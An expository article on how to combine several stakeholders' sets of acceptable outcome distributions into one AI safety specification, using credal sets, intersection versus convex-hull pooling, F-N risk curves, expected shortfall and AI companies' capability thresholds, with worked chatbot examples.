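# Combining many stakeholders' sets of acceptable risk distributions into one AI safety specification

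## Acceptable risk as a set of probability distributions

A chatbot may answer one user's question well, decline another's and give a third user dangerous advice. Its developer cannot predict which request will lead to which result, but can at best say how often each kind of result will occur. Safety requirements for AI systems with many users therefore tend to limit probabilities, for example by allowing at most 2% of replies to be harmful. Such a limit divides the probability distributions that a system might produce into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

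A regulator, a hospital that buys a chatbot and the patients who talk to it may each accept risk distributions that the others reject. An engineer needs a single requirement to test the system or prove a mathematical statement about it, so somebody has to combine the separate sets into one. A function that does this is a *pooling rule*, and the set it returns is the *pooled specification*. A simple pooling rule is to keep only the distributions that every stakeholder accepts, but there may be none. If the rule instead keeps every distribution that at least one stakeholder accepts, along with all mixtures of these, the resulting set may include every possible distribution.

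The problem draws on two older fields, social choice theory and imprecise probability. Social choice theory, which grew out of the study of voting, is about how to derive a group's decision from its members' views. Imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy, represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions when choosing a single one would imply too much knowledge. Its tools suit the problem, but statisticians and philosophers built most of them for opinions about what is true, whereas a safety specification is a demand about what is allowed to happen.

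### A chatbot with three outcomes

A chatbot's replies might fall into three classes: helpful replies, refusals and harmful replies. An *outcome distribution* gives the probability of each class, so (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) describes a chatbot that helps with 95% of requests, refuses 4% and responds harmfully to 1%. The three probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to one. The set of all triples that meet these conditions is the *simplex*. With three outcomes, it is a triangle with one corner for each outcome, and a chatbot that refuses everything is at the corner (0, 1, 0). With four outcomes, it is a tetrahedron. In general, the simplex for *m* outcomes has *m* corners. It has *m* − 1 dimensions because the last probability follows from the others.

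The choice of outcomes limits which preferences stakeholders can express. If "harmful" is a single outcome, it covers both a rude reply and working instructions for a weapon, and a stakeholder who cares about the difference cannot express it until someone splits that outcome in two.

In an example with two stakeholders, a regulator accepts any distribution in which harm has a probability of at most 2%, and sets no limit on refusals. A customer accepts any distribution in which refusals have a probability of at most 10%, and sets no limit on harm. These are round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. A service that handles a million requests a day and does harm in 2% of them does harm 20,000 times a day. The customer may still care about harm. People who expect a regulator to deal with it often state only the requirement that nobody else will state for them.

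Each stakeholder's *acceptable set* is the part of the triangle on one side of a straight line. In more dimensions, the line becomes a flat boundary, and the region on one side of it is a *halfspace*. A short list of corners completely describes a straight-sided set, since every other point in the set is a mixture of the corners.

| Acceptable to | Condition | Corners (helpful, refused, harmful) |
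| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | harmful ≤ 0.02 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.98, 0.02), (0.98, 0, 0.02) |
| Customer | refused ≤ 0.10 | (1, 0, 0), (0.90, 0.10, 0), (0, 0.10, 0.90), (0, 0, 1) |
| Both | both limits | (1, 0, 0), (0.90, 0.10, 0), (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), (0.98, 0, 0.02) |

When drawn, the regulator's set is a thin strip along the side of the triangle from "helpful" to "refused", and the customer's set is a wider strip along the side from "helpful" to "harmful". The strips overlap in a small quadrilateral at the "helpful" corner. At its innermost point, (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), the probabilities of refusal and harm both reach their limits.

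### Mixtures, bounds and pooling rules

A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. This means that if *p* and *q* belong to the set, so does the mixture λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q* for every λ between 0 and 1. If an operator sends a random fraction λ of requests to a chatbot version with outcome distribution *p* and the rest to a version with outcome distribution *q*, the service's overall outcome distribution is this mixture. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives the example of a deployment that routes 90% of traffic to a capable but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback.

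The regulator's set is convex because the harm rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the harm rates of its parts. For example, the regulator accepts both (0.98, 0, 0.02) and the chatbot that refuses everything. An even mixture of the two is (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), which the regulator also accepts because its harm rate is halfway between 2% and zero. The customer's set is convex for the same reason, but some requirements produce sets that are not. Another customer might want a predictable product that either always answers or always refuses. That customer's set is not convex because it contains the two extremes but no mixture of them.

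A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, usually convex and closed. Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a harm rate of exactly 2% counts as acceptable. The simplest summary of a credal set is a pair of numbers for each event. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. In the regulator's set, harm has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.02, while refusal ranges from 0 to 1. In the region that both stakeholders accept, harm ranges from 0 to 0.02, refusal from 0 to 0.10 and help from 0.88 to 1.

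The floor of 0.88, which neither stakeholder asked for, follows from the two ceilings, because any outcome that is neither a refusal nor harmful is helpful. In general, the lower probability of an event equals one minus the upper probability of its complement. Checking the corners of a straight-sided set is enough to find these bounds, because an event's probability is a linear function of the distribution and so takes its largest and smallest values at corners.

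A pooling rule is a function *F* that takes one set per stakeholder, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and returns another set *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) in the same simplex. One such rule, the *intersection*, keeps the distributions that belong to every *A*ᵢ. Another, the *convex hull*, returns the smallest convex set that contains all the *A*ᵢ, which consists of all mixtures of their members.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published account of such functions for requirements. In its model, each voter has a utility for every option and accepts the options whose utility reaches that voter's threshold. The group's rule, called a solution concept, then returns the options that receive "societal consent", which may be all, some or none of them. The options may form a finite list or fill a polytope, a straight-sided solid of any dimension, so a simplex of outcome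 distributions fits the model.

Dong and colleagues treat the result as a pre-selection of consented options from which somebody else later chooses which to enact, so they ask that every option in the set be defensible by itself. A pooled specification has to meet the same standard, because once a developer has shown that a system's distribution lies inside the set, nobody can use the specification to object to where in the set it lies. A group should therefore exclude any distribution it would be unhappy to see deployed.

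### Why safety researchers want limits on probabilities

Much of the interest in specifications of this form comes from researchers who want AI systems to come with proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* gives a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

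Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing can find faults but can't rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Extensive testing can support an estimate of the failure rate. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate assumes that the test conditions persist. They point out that human drivers may begin to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and then the estimate no longer applies.

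A proof about a world model can cover conditions that no tester tried. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made this the basis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. Dalrymple argues that an evaluation, which tests a model on a finite set of prompts and estimates how often its answers are unsafe, gives little confidence about other prompts. He wanted a guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions.

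The tool was to be a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proofs about another AI system before that system may act. Its primary task is to prove that the AI satisfies a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. This bound has to refer to the world outside the machine. An engineer can state some useful properties using only inputs and outputs, for example that small changes to an image do not change the answer, but stating that nobody gets hurt requires a model of the AI's surroundings.

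Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version, which shows where an acceptable set enters:

- A *policy* π is the system's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it has observed and done so far.
- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. If the modellers are sure of the probabilities, the set has one member. If they are not, it can be a credal set.
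- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the answer lies in a permissible range.

For the chatbot, let ψ be the highest probability of harm that the world model allows when the system follows π. The regulator's permissible range is then 0 to 0.02. The customer needs a second function, for refusals, with a permissible range of 0 to 0.10. A verifier that has the pooled specification can use one function for both, such as one that equals 1 if every distribution the model allows lies in the pooled set and 0 otherwise.

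Most of machine learning works with a score to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues use a set instead because they require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise can stop. That pressure is dangerous where the specification is only a proxy for what people want, because hard optimisation tends to make the proxy diverge from the goal. A chatbot with a harm rate of 1% is inside the regulator's set, and lowering the rate to 0.5% would not satisfy the specification any better. The drawback is that the set gives a developer no reason to make that improvement, even if it would take almost no effort.

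Any such proof is only as strong as the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved to meet the specification over *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this bound is about 90%, which leaves up to about a 10% chance of failure, far more than a 2% limit on harm. They also concede that strong guarantees are very hard to produce, even for fairly simple properties of software. A pooled specification is still usable without a proof, because a statistician can estimate the three rates from a sample and compare the estimate, with its margin of error, to the same set.

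Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should ideally determine. One such criterion is a societal risk curve, which sets the maximum frequency of accidents of each size. Their definition leaves open how a deliberating group with several incompatible curves, or a regulator and a customer with different limits, should arrive at one specification.

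### Who asked for a pooling rule

Dalrymple saw the gap as a hazard of the programme itself, because a method for building AI systems that provably obey arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the people a system affects have had no say in its specification. He therefore planned a part of the programme, Technical Area 1.4, for processes through which diverse groups could deliberate about acceptable risks.

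ARIA put the request to researchers on 15 October 2024 in a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). It offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million to between two and six teams. The open problems it listed included finding "quantitative bargaining solutions", or other social choice mechanisms, for stakeholders whose goals and risk tolerances differ irreconcilably, and finding ways to elicit societal risk curves. The call describes these curves as plots of the cumulative frequency of hazardous events against the number of deaths. Engineers use them for nuclear power and aviation, and ARIA wanted to adapt them to high-stakes AI. Each point on such a curve limits the probability of a class of outcomes, much as the regulator's 2% does.

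The call also specified the form of the outputs that ARIA would count as success. These included mathematical theories that could serve as problem specifications for safety verification, and algorithms that the programme's modelling software could call. A written summary of public attitudes would not have met either description.

ARIA chose six teams, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists one of their projects as "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" (ASPAI), led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. Brill also co-wrote the work on societal consent. ASPAI also funded *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), one of several 2026 papers on finding a good random choice among model versions by asking stakeholders yes-or-no questions. Choo, Goldberg and Teh look for a random choice that everyone accepts, and *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder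 Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) covers choices that the fewest stakeholders reject.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also raises this problem. It lists balancing competing preferences as a key direction for future work and suggests that combining social choice theory with multi-objective techniques may help. ARIA's call went further than this research agenda by tying the question to a specification that software must be able to read.

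In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, to which it had assigned £18 million. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. By December 2026 ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* programme page to invite proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

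Ammann's thesis repeats the request for quantitative bargaining solutions and extends it to cases where information about people's risk attitudes is partial or uncertain. The gatekeeper is no longer likely to become a world standard, so one setting that would have required a pooled specification is gone. But anyone who verifies a system for more than one party, such as a national regulator or a hospital's purchasing department, still faces much the same aggregation problem.

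### Opinions and requirements

A credal set can contain either the distributions that somebody thinks may be the true one (a *belief set*) or the distributions that somebody would tolerate (an *acceptable set*). The geometry is the same, and in both cases a smaller set is a stronger claim. But the consequences of getting the set wrong differ, and this reverses the character of the two basic pooling rules.

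Suppose two engineers estimate the harm rate of a finished chatbot. The first believes it lies between 0.5% and 1.5%, the second between 1% and 3%. The intersection of these ranges, from 1% to 1.5%, contains the true rate only if both engineers are right. The hull, from 0.5% to 3%, contains it if either of them is. If the true rate is 2.5%, a manager who used the intersection has ruled it out. The hull is therefore the more cautious way to combine beliefs.

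Requirements have no hidden true value that the pooled set could miss. A system inside the intersection of the regulator's and the customer's sets meets both of their demands, so intersection is the strict rule. The hull is permissive, and in this example it admits every distribution. The regulator accepts the chatbot that always refuses, (0, 1, 0), because it does no harm. The customer, whose only limit is on refusals, accepts the chatbot that always does harm, (0, 0, 1). Both accept (1, 0, 0). These three points are the corners of the simplex, so their mixtures fill it. The hull therefore admits (0, 0.5, 0.5), a chatbot that refuses half of all requests and does harm in the other half, although the regulator and the customer both reject it.

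The same two sets can also be read as beliefs. The regulator then believes that harm occurs in at most 2% of cases and has no view about refusals. The customer believes that at most 10% of requests are refused and has no view about harm. The hull is again the whole triangle, which now means that the group claims to know nothing. This wastes what both people know, and is probably a poor way to pool opinions that do not conflict, but it endangers nobody by itself. When the sets are requirements, the whole triangle means that anything may be deployed. The hull permits whatever either person left unlimited, so it permits harm because the customer set no limit on it, whereas in the belief reading the customer only lacked information about harm.

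Most of the literature on pooling probabilities concerns beliefs. A standard rule is the linear opinion pool, which takes a weighted average of the individual distributions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses it to combine the judgements of several AI agents after a debate, so an agent that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 contributes more to that answer's pooled probability than one that gives it 0.6. If these two agents have equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.795. Averaging makes sense because the agents are estimating the same thing and each may have part of the evidence. One can also check later how good the average was and give more weight next time to the agents that did well.

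None of this applies to requirements without further argument. If one regulator allows a harm rate of 2% and another allows 10%, the average limit is 6%, but no fact makes 6% more accurate than 2%. A weight has to represent something like a stakeholder's exposure to the harm or legal authority over the system, rather than expertise or past accuracy. People will dispute such weights on moral and political grounds, and a record of forecasts can't settle those disputes. A theorem used to justify a rule for combining beliefs may still hold mathematically when the sets are requirements, but one has to check whether each of its conditions is still attractive.

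A system passes verification if its belief set lies entirely inside the acceptable set. A world model that returns a credal set provides this belief set, which contains the outcome distributions that the system might produce, as far as the modellers know. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in this way, because nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. The world model then includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one.

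Suppose the world model puts the chatbot's harm rate between 0.5% and 1.5% and its refusal rate between 6% and 12%. Every distribution in that range satisfies the regulator, but some exceed the customer's 10% limit on refusals. The chatbot fails the customer's requirement because the developer can't rule out a refusal rate above 10%, even though the actual rate could well be 7%. The developer can respond by changing the chatbot or by studying it more closely to narrow the range.

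A system passes the test if the belief set is included in the acceptable set, so a larger belief set makes the test harder to pass, and so does a smaller acceptable set. In the example of the two engineers, the regulator's limit is 2%. If their manager pools the opinions by intersection, the highest harm rate in the pooled set is 1.5% and the chatbot passes. If the manager uses the hull, the highest rate is 3% and the chatbot fails. A team that wants to err on the side of safety will tend to use the hull for its experts' beliefs and the intersection for its stakeholders' requirements, but it will then reject some systems that were good enough.

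The two sets also behave differently when empty. If no distribution satisfies every stakeholder, the pooled specification is empty and no system can pass, which is frustrating but safe. If the second engineer instead believes that the harm rate is between 2% and 3%, the engineers' ranges no longer overlap and the pooled belief set is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a program that checks only for inclusion would certify the chatbot for any requirement, simply because the engineers disagree about how dangerous it is.

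## What common safety requirements look like as sets

The regulator and the customer each cap the probability of a single outcome. Other stakeholders limit an average loss, the frequency of accidents of each size, or the severity of the worst cases. Many of these requirements also give halfspaces or intersections of halfspaces. Some give nonconvex sets, and some do not define a set until somebody supplies a missing number.

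### Averages, percentiles and proportions

A ceiling on expected loss gives a halfspace for the same reason as a ceiling on a probability. For example, a hospital might count a harmful reply as a loss of 100 and a refusal as a loss of 5, and allow an average loss of at most 1.5 per reply. This condition is linear in the probabilities: 5 × refused + 100 × harmful ≤ 1.5. The hospital accepts a refusal rate of up to 30% from a chatbot that never gives harmful replies, but only up to 10% if 1% of replies are harmful. The boundary in the triangle is a slanted line because the highest acceptable refusal rate falls as the rate of harmful replies rises.

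Limits on percentiles are also linear. Requiring the 90th percentile of loss to be at most 5 means that losses above 5 may have a total probability of at most 10%. Limits on proportions are linear too. For example, "at most one harmful reply in ten may be severe" becomes severe ≤ 0.1 × (severe + mild). This requirement doesn't limit overall harm, so it accepts a chatbot whose every reply is mildly harmful.

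A stakeholder with a linear requirement can still be averse to risk, because, as *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* points out, a utility function can include that aversion. Someone who dreads disasters can count an accident with 1,000 deaths as 10,000 times as bad as one with a single death, and the average is still linear in the probabilities. However, the set doesn't determine the scale of the losses, so nobody can tell from it how much the stakeholder minds a violation. The hospital, for example, would accept exactly the same chatbots if it multiplied its losses and its limit by ten.

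### Limits on accidents of every size

The societal risk curves that ARIA wants to adapt to AI limit many probabilities at once. Let *N* be the number of people whom an accident at a chemical plant kills in a given year, with *N* = 0 if there is no fatal accident. An F-N curve plots, for each number *n*, the frequency *F* of accidents with at least *n* deaths. Frequencies are expected numbers of accidents per year, but for accidents this rare they nearly equal yearly probabilities. Regulators compare the curve with a criterion line, for which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form

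P(*N* ≥ *n*) ≤ *C* / *n*^α for every *n* ≥ 1.

The constant *C* is the limit for accidents with at least one death, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens as *n* grows. For accidents with ten times as many deaths, the limit is ten times lower if α = 1 and a hundred times lower if α = 2. P(*N* ≥ *n*) is a sum of outcome probabilities, so the limit for each *n* defines a halfspace, and the acceptable set is the intersection of these halfspaces.

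| Criterion | Condition, per year |
| --- | --- |
| Dutch line for hazardous installations | P(*N* ≥ *n*) ≤ 0.001/*n*² for every *n*, which is 10⁻⁵ at 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ at 100 and 10⁻⁹ at 1,000 |
| British limit for major industrial sites | P(*N* ≥ 50) ≤ 1/5,000 |
| Hong Kong cut-off | P(*N* > 1,000) ≤ 10⁻⁹ |

At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times stricter than the British limit. Because the British limit is a single halfspace, a plant that killed 49 people every year would satisfy it, and the regulator has to rely on other rules to stop such a plant. A line can also have gaps if an authority checks it at only a few points. The Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2002), defines group risk by the probabilities of at least 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. A plant with a 10⁻⁵ chance of killing 99 people passes at all three points, although that probability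 is almost 100 times what the full line allows at 99 deaths.

The Hong Kong Planning Department uses the cut-off together with two sloping lines. Two officials, Hung and Lee (2020), explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that the government wanted to keep hazardous plants away from crowded districts altogether because the city is so densely populated.

An F-N line also limits the average number of deaths, because that average is the sum of P(*N* ≥ *n*) over all *n* ≥ 1. The Dutch line limits it to 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.0016 deaths a year. But a plant can meet this limit on the average and still exceed the line. For example, a plant with a 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ annual chance of killing 1,000 people has the same average but exceeds the line by a factor of 1,600. According to *International Comparison on the Application of Societal Risk Criteria*, offshore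 oil and gas operators use the average, mainly to compare options. The same paper warns that countries differ in which people they count, so the limits in the table are not strictly comparable.

In 1997, Andrew Evans and N. Verlander argued that criterion lines give inconsistent judgements. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates the argument with a limit of 1/*n*. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Each system just touches the line. Together they should just touch a line twice as high, but they reach only 55% of it.

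Mixtures make the objection clearer, because two rejected systems can combine into an accepted one. If both kinds of accident were one and a half times as frequent, each system would break the line. An even mixture of the two would have 0.0825 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths and 0.0075 with at least 100, which is within both limits. This can't happen with a halfspace, because the distributions outside it also form a convex set. Evans and Verlander propose judging systems by their average harm instead, which gives a halfspace.

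The argument is persuasive for one person who measures all harm on a single scale, but much less so for a group. Suppose one chatbot has a 3% harm rate and no refusals, which fails the regulator's requirement, and another has a 12% refusal rate and no harm, which fails the customer's. If each handles half the requests, the overall harm rate is 1.5% and the refusal rate is 6%, which satisfies both requirements. The regulator and the customer are not being inconsistent if they accept this mixture, even though each chatbot alone fails one of their requirements.

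### Requirements that reject mixtures

The expected shortfall at 10% is the mean loss in the worst 10% of cases. A stakeholder who limits it to 5 would accept both system A, which always loses 5, and system B, which loses 50 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing. B's worst 10% of cases are that 1% and another 9% with no loss, so their mean loss is (0.01 × 50)/0.10 = 5.

A coin toss between A and B loses 50 with probability 0.5%, 5 with probability 50%, and nothing otherwise. The worst tenth of cases consists of the 0.5% that lose 50 and another 9.5% that lose 5. Its mean loss is (0.005 × 50 + 0.095 × 5)/0.10 = 7.25, so the stakeholder rejects the coin toss. A loss of 50 is half as likely as under B alone, but losses of 5 from A have replaced the harmless cases in B's worst tenth.

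A standard formula for expected shortfall shows the cause. For a random loss *L* with distribution *p*,

ES(*p*) = min over *t* of { *t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] / 0.10 }.

For a fixed *t*, the expression in braces is linear in *p*. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture's score is at least the weighted average of its parts' scores, and sometimes higher. A distribution meets the limit if some *t* brings the expression down to 5 or less, so the acceptable set is a union of halfspaces, whereas an F-N line gives an intersection. A meets the limit with *t* = 5 and B with *t* = 0, but no *t* brings the expression down to 5 or less for the coin toss.

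Variance behaves in the same way, since it is the minimum over *m* of E[(*L* − *m*)²]. A guaranteed loss of 0 and a guaranteed loss of 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 25. Under any variance limit below 25, both losses are acceptable but the mixture is not.

Similar requirements exist outside finance. The Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences proposed that the yearly number of deaths in the whole country from a given activity should satisfy E(*N*) + 3σ(*N*) ≤ 100β, where σ is the standard deviation and β is larger for risks that people take voluntarily. For flooding β is 0.1, so the limit is 10. A certainty of exactly ten deaths scores 10 and passes, and a certainty of no deaths scores 0 and also passes. An even chance of ten deaths or none has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so it scores 20 and fails. This is a serious defect,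 because the rule rejects a gamble that never kills more than ten people but accepts ten certain deaths. Expected shortfall can also reject mixtures, but it never prefers a distribution that is worse in every case.

TU Delft relates the committee's rule to the Dutch F-N line. If each of *K* independent sites has a small probability *p* of an accident that kills *n* people, the standard deviation of the national total is about *n*√(*Kp*). If we neglect the mean, the rule becomes 3*n*√(*Kp*) ≤ 100β, or *p* ≤ (100β / 3√*K*)² / *n*². With β = 0.03 and 1,000 sites, the constant is 0.001, as in the table. The square in the Dutch line corresponds to the standard deviation in the national rule. The local line is convex even though the national rule is not. The derivation considers only sites where every accident has the same size, and the two rules differ for sites whose accidents vary in size.

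Financial mathematicians call expected shortfall a convex risk measure because it favors spreading money over several assets, which can be confused here with mixing distributions. If a developer splits a year's traffic evenly between A and B, and losses are proportional to traffic, the year's loss is 2.5 for certain plus another 25 with probability 1%. Its expected shortfall is exactly 5, so the split passes. The coin toss fails because it assigns the whole year to one system. Routing half the traffic to each version produces a mixture when the outcome is a single reply, but generally not when it is a year's total loss, so the stakeholder has to say which outcome the requirement refers to.

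Pooling rules that rely on convex sets therefore make an assumption about stakeholders. One can test this assumption by asking whether a stakeholder who accepts two systems would also accept a coin toss between them. If the answer is no, replacing the set with its convex hull adds distributions that the stakeholder rejects. In the example, the hull contains the coin toss, which scores 7.25, and a mixture of one part A to ten parts B, which scores 9.09. Both exceed the limit of 5.

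A safer repair is to fix *t* and keep only the halfspace for that value, which lies inside the stakeholder's set but may exclude much of it. With *t* = 5, no loss above 5 may ever occur, which rules out B. With *t* = 0, the average loss may be at most 0.5, which rules out A. The group can also leave the set unchanged and let each developer specify a value of *t* that works for their system. The verifier then checks only one linear condition.

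### When a distribution is not enough

Hong Kong's interim guidelines of 1990 divided societal risks into acceptable and unacceptable. In 1993 the government added a region between them, where an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whether a plant in this region is acceptable depends on what further safety measures would cost.

British law contains the same duty, and *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, rough figures for applying it. Inspectors divide a measure's cost per death prevented by the value of preventing a death, about £1 million. A company may refuse the measure only if this ratio is grossly high, which means at least 10 for risks that are almost intolerable and at least 1 or 2 for risks that are nearly negligible. If a measure cost £5 million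 per death prevented, the company would have to adopt it for an almost intolerable risk but could probably refuse it for a nearly negligible one.

Two plants with the same outcome distribution can thus receive different verdicts because only one could be improved cheaply. ALARP gives developers an incentive to keep reducing risk that a fixed acceptable set does not, but it makes acceptance depend on the achievable set. One could pool such a requirement with others by using only the region that is acceptable without further argument. This is strict, since it excludes every plant that would have passed because further improvement cost too much.

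The Dutch line also did not settle whether a risk was acceptable. NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, describes it as an orientation value, not a hard legal norm. According to TU Delft, the authorities had to justify a plant's risk even if it was below the line. Since 2024, a new Environment Act has relied on "attention areas" instead. Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023) explains that these are places where people in buildings may lack sufficient protection from an accident without extra measures. The new approach leaves less for a program to check, and Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on planning law, describes it as less technical.

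### Thresholds at AI companies

The large AI companies publish policies specifying which dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used in mid-2026 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in the policies of nine of twelve companies and conditions for halting development in eight. Few of the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons come close to defining a set of acceptable risk distributions.

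| Text | What it specifies | What a set would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind on cyberattacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | A unit of harm and a number for "severe" |
| OpenAI on cyberattacks, level "High" | An ability, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The harm that would result, and how much is acceptable |
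| Anthropic on cyberattacks | No threshold since February 2026 | A threshold |
| California's AI safety law, SB-53 | An event: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A maximum probability |

Google DeepMind's wording has the form of a halfspace but gives no numerical threshold. For a fixed baseline, the additional expected harm is linear in the outcome distribution, but each reading of "severe" gives a different boundary. Both SB-53 and the British limit for industrial sites concern accidents with about 50 deaths, but only the British limit defines a set, because it also specifies a maximum frequency of "once in 5,000 years".

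OpenAI's threshold is a condition on the system rather than on the outcomes. The same model can have very different outcome distributions depending on whether anybody can download it or only vetted customers can use it. Anterola and colleagues translate ability into harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their probability of success and the harm per success, then adjusting for how widely the model is available. They estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would cause an additional $67.9 billion of harm a year if it were on a public interface. A developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the harm below $1 billion. That percentage is too uncertain to use as a limit, because the estimate starts from a figure for worldwide cybercrime that could be five times too high and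 the adjustments for access are guesses.

These differences affected how the companies handled two models that April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten runs, but Anthropic's policy had no applicable threshold, so any restriction on the model had to come from a separate decision.

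The thresholds for biological weapons are more alike, but no more precise. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic asks whether it would "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Anthropic conceded that many models already cross its higher threshold, for novel weapons, if it is read literally. It does not apply the threshold literally because it thinks that would miss the risk that the policy is about. An outside verifier cannot check a system against a boundary that the developer interprets case by case.

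Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum for cyberattacks, that extra safeguards should apply once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack with a fixed computing budget is distinguishable from zero. They chose zero because a figure such as 5% would be harder to defend. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger the safeguards. But with the interval they use, any completed run puts the lower end above zero. A positive limit would avoid this, but they would have to defend the number.

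The proposed minimum defines a set of distributions over test results. Intersecting it with a set of distributions over deaths or refusals requires a world model that connects success in the test to harm outside it.

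## Requiring every stakeholder's approval

Under the *intersection rule*, a distribution needs every stakeholder's approval. If the acceptable sets are halfspaces, putting all their inequalities into one list defines the combined set. For the regulator and the customer, the list has five entries: each of the three probabilities is at least 0, harm is at most 0.02, and refusals are at most 0.10.

At each corner of the pooled set, two of these conditions hold with equality. Two of the ten possible pairs can't occur, because harm can't be both 0 and 0.02, and refusals can't be both 0 and 0.10. Each of the remaining eight pairs determines a point. Four of these points break a limit, such as the one representing the chatbot that refuses everything. The other four are the corners of the quadrilateral where the regulator's and the customer's sets overlap.

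Adding a stakeholder adds a line to the list. The hospital's requirement, 5 × refused + 100 × harmful ≤ 1.5, cuts off the two corners with a harm rate of 2% and replaces them with (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). The highest possible harm rate is now 1.5%, so the regulator's 2% limit no longer excludes anything.

The group should intersect the sets themselves, not tables of their bounds. Miranda, Troffaes and Destercke (2014), in *A Geometric and Game-Theoretic Study of the Conjunction of Possibility Measures*, apply the rule to experts' opinions and show that the smaller of two upper probabilities can be higher than the intersection allows. For example, in both the regulator's set and the customer's set, the probability that a reply is either a refusal or harmful can be as high as 1, so the smaller of the two bounds is 1. In the intersection, that probability is at most 0.12.

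The sets must also describe the same thing. Cano, Moral and Verdegay-López (2013), in *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities*, intersect two reports about an urn, one putting the chance of a red ball between 0.75 and 0.85 and the other between 0.8 and 0.9, and conclude that it is between 0.8 and 0.85. They allow this only if both reports hold under the same conditions. Stakeholders' requirements can easily differ in what they measure. For example, a regulator may count harmful replies to risky prompts, while a customer counts refusals of harmless requests. An engineer can fix this by using outcomes that record both the request and the reply, such as "harmless request, refused". Each limit then applies to a proportion of these outcomes and is still a linear requirement.

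### Vetoes and exaggeration

If a pooling rule never returns a distribution that some stakeholder rejects, everything it returns lies in the intersection of the acceptable sets. Intersection is therefore the most permissive such rule, and any stricter rule would exclude distributions that everyone accepts. A stakeholder without requirements accepts the whole simplex and so doesn't affect the result. Neither does a second regulator with the same 2% limit.

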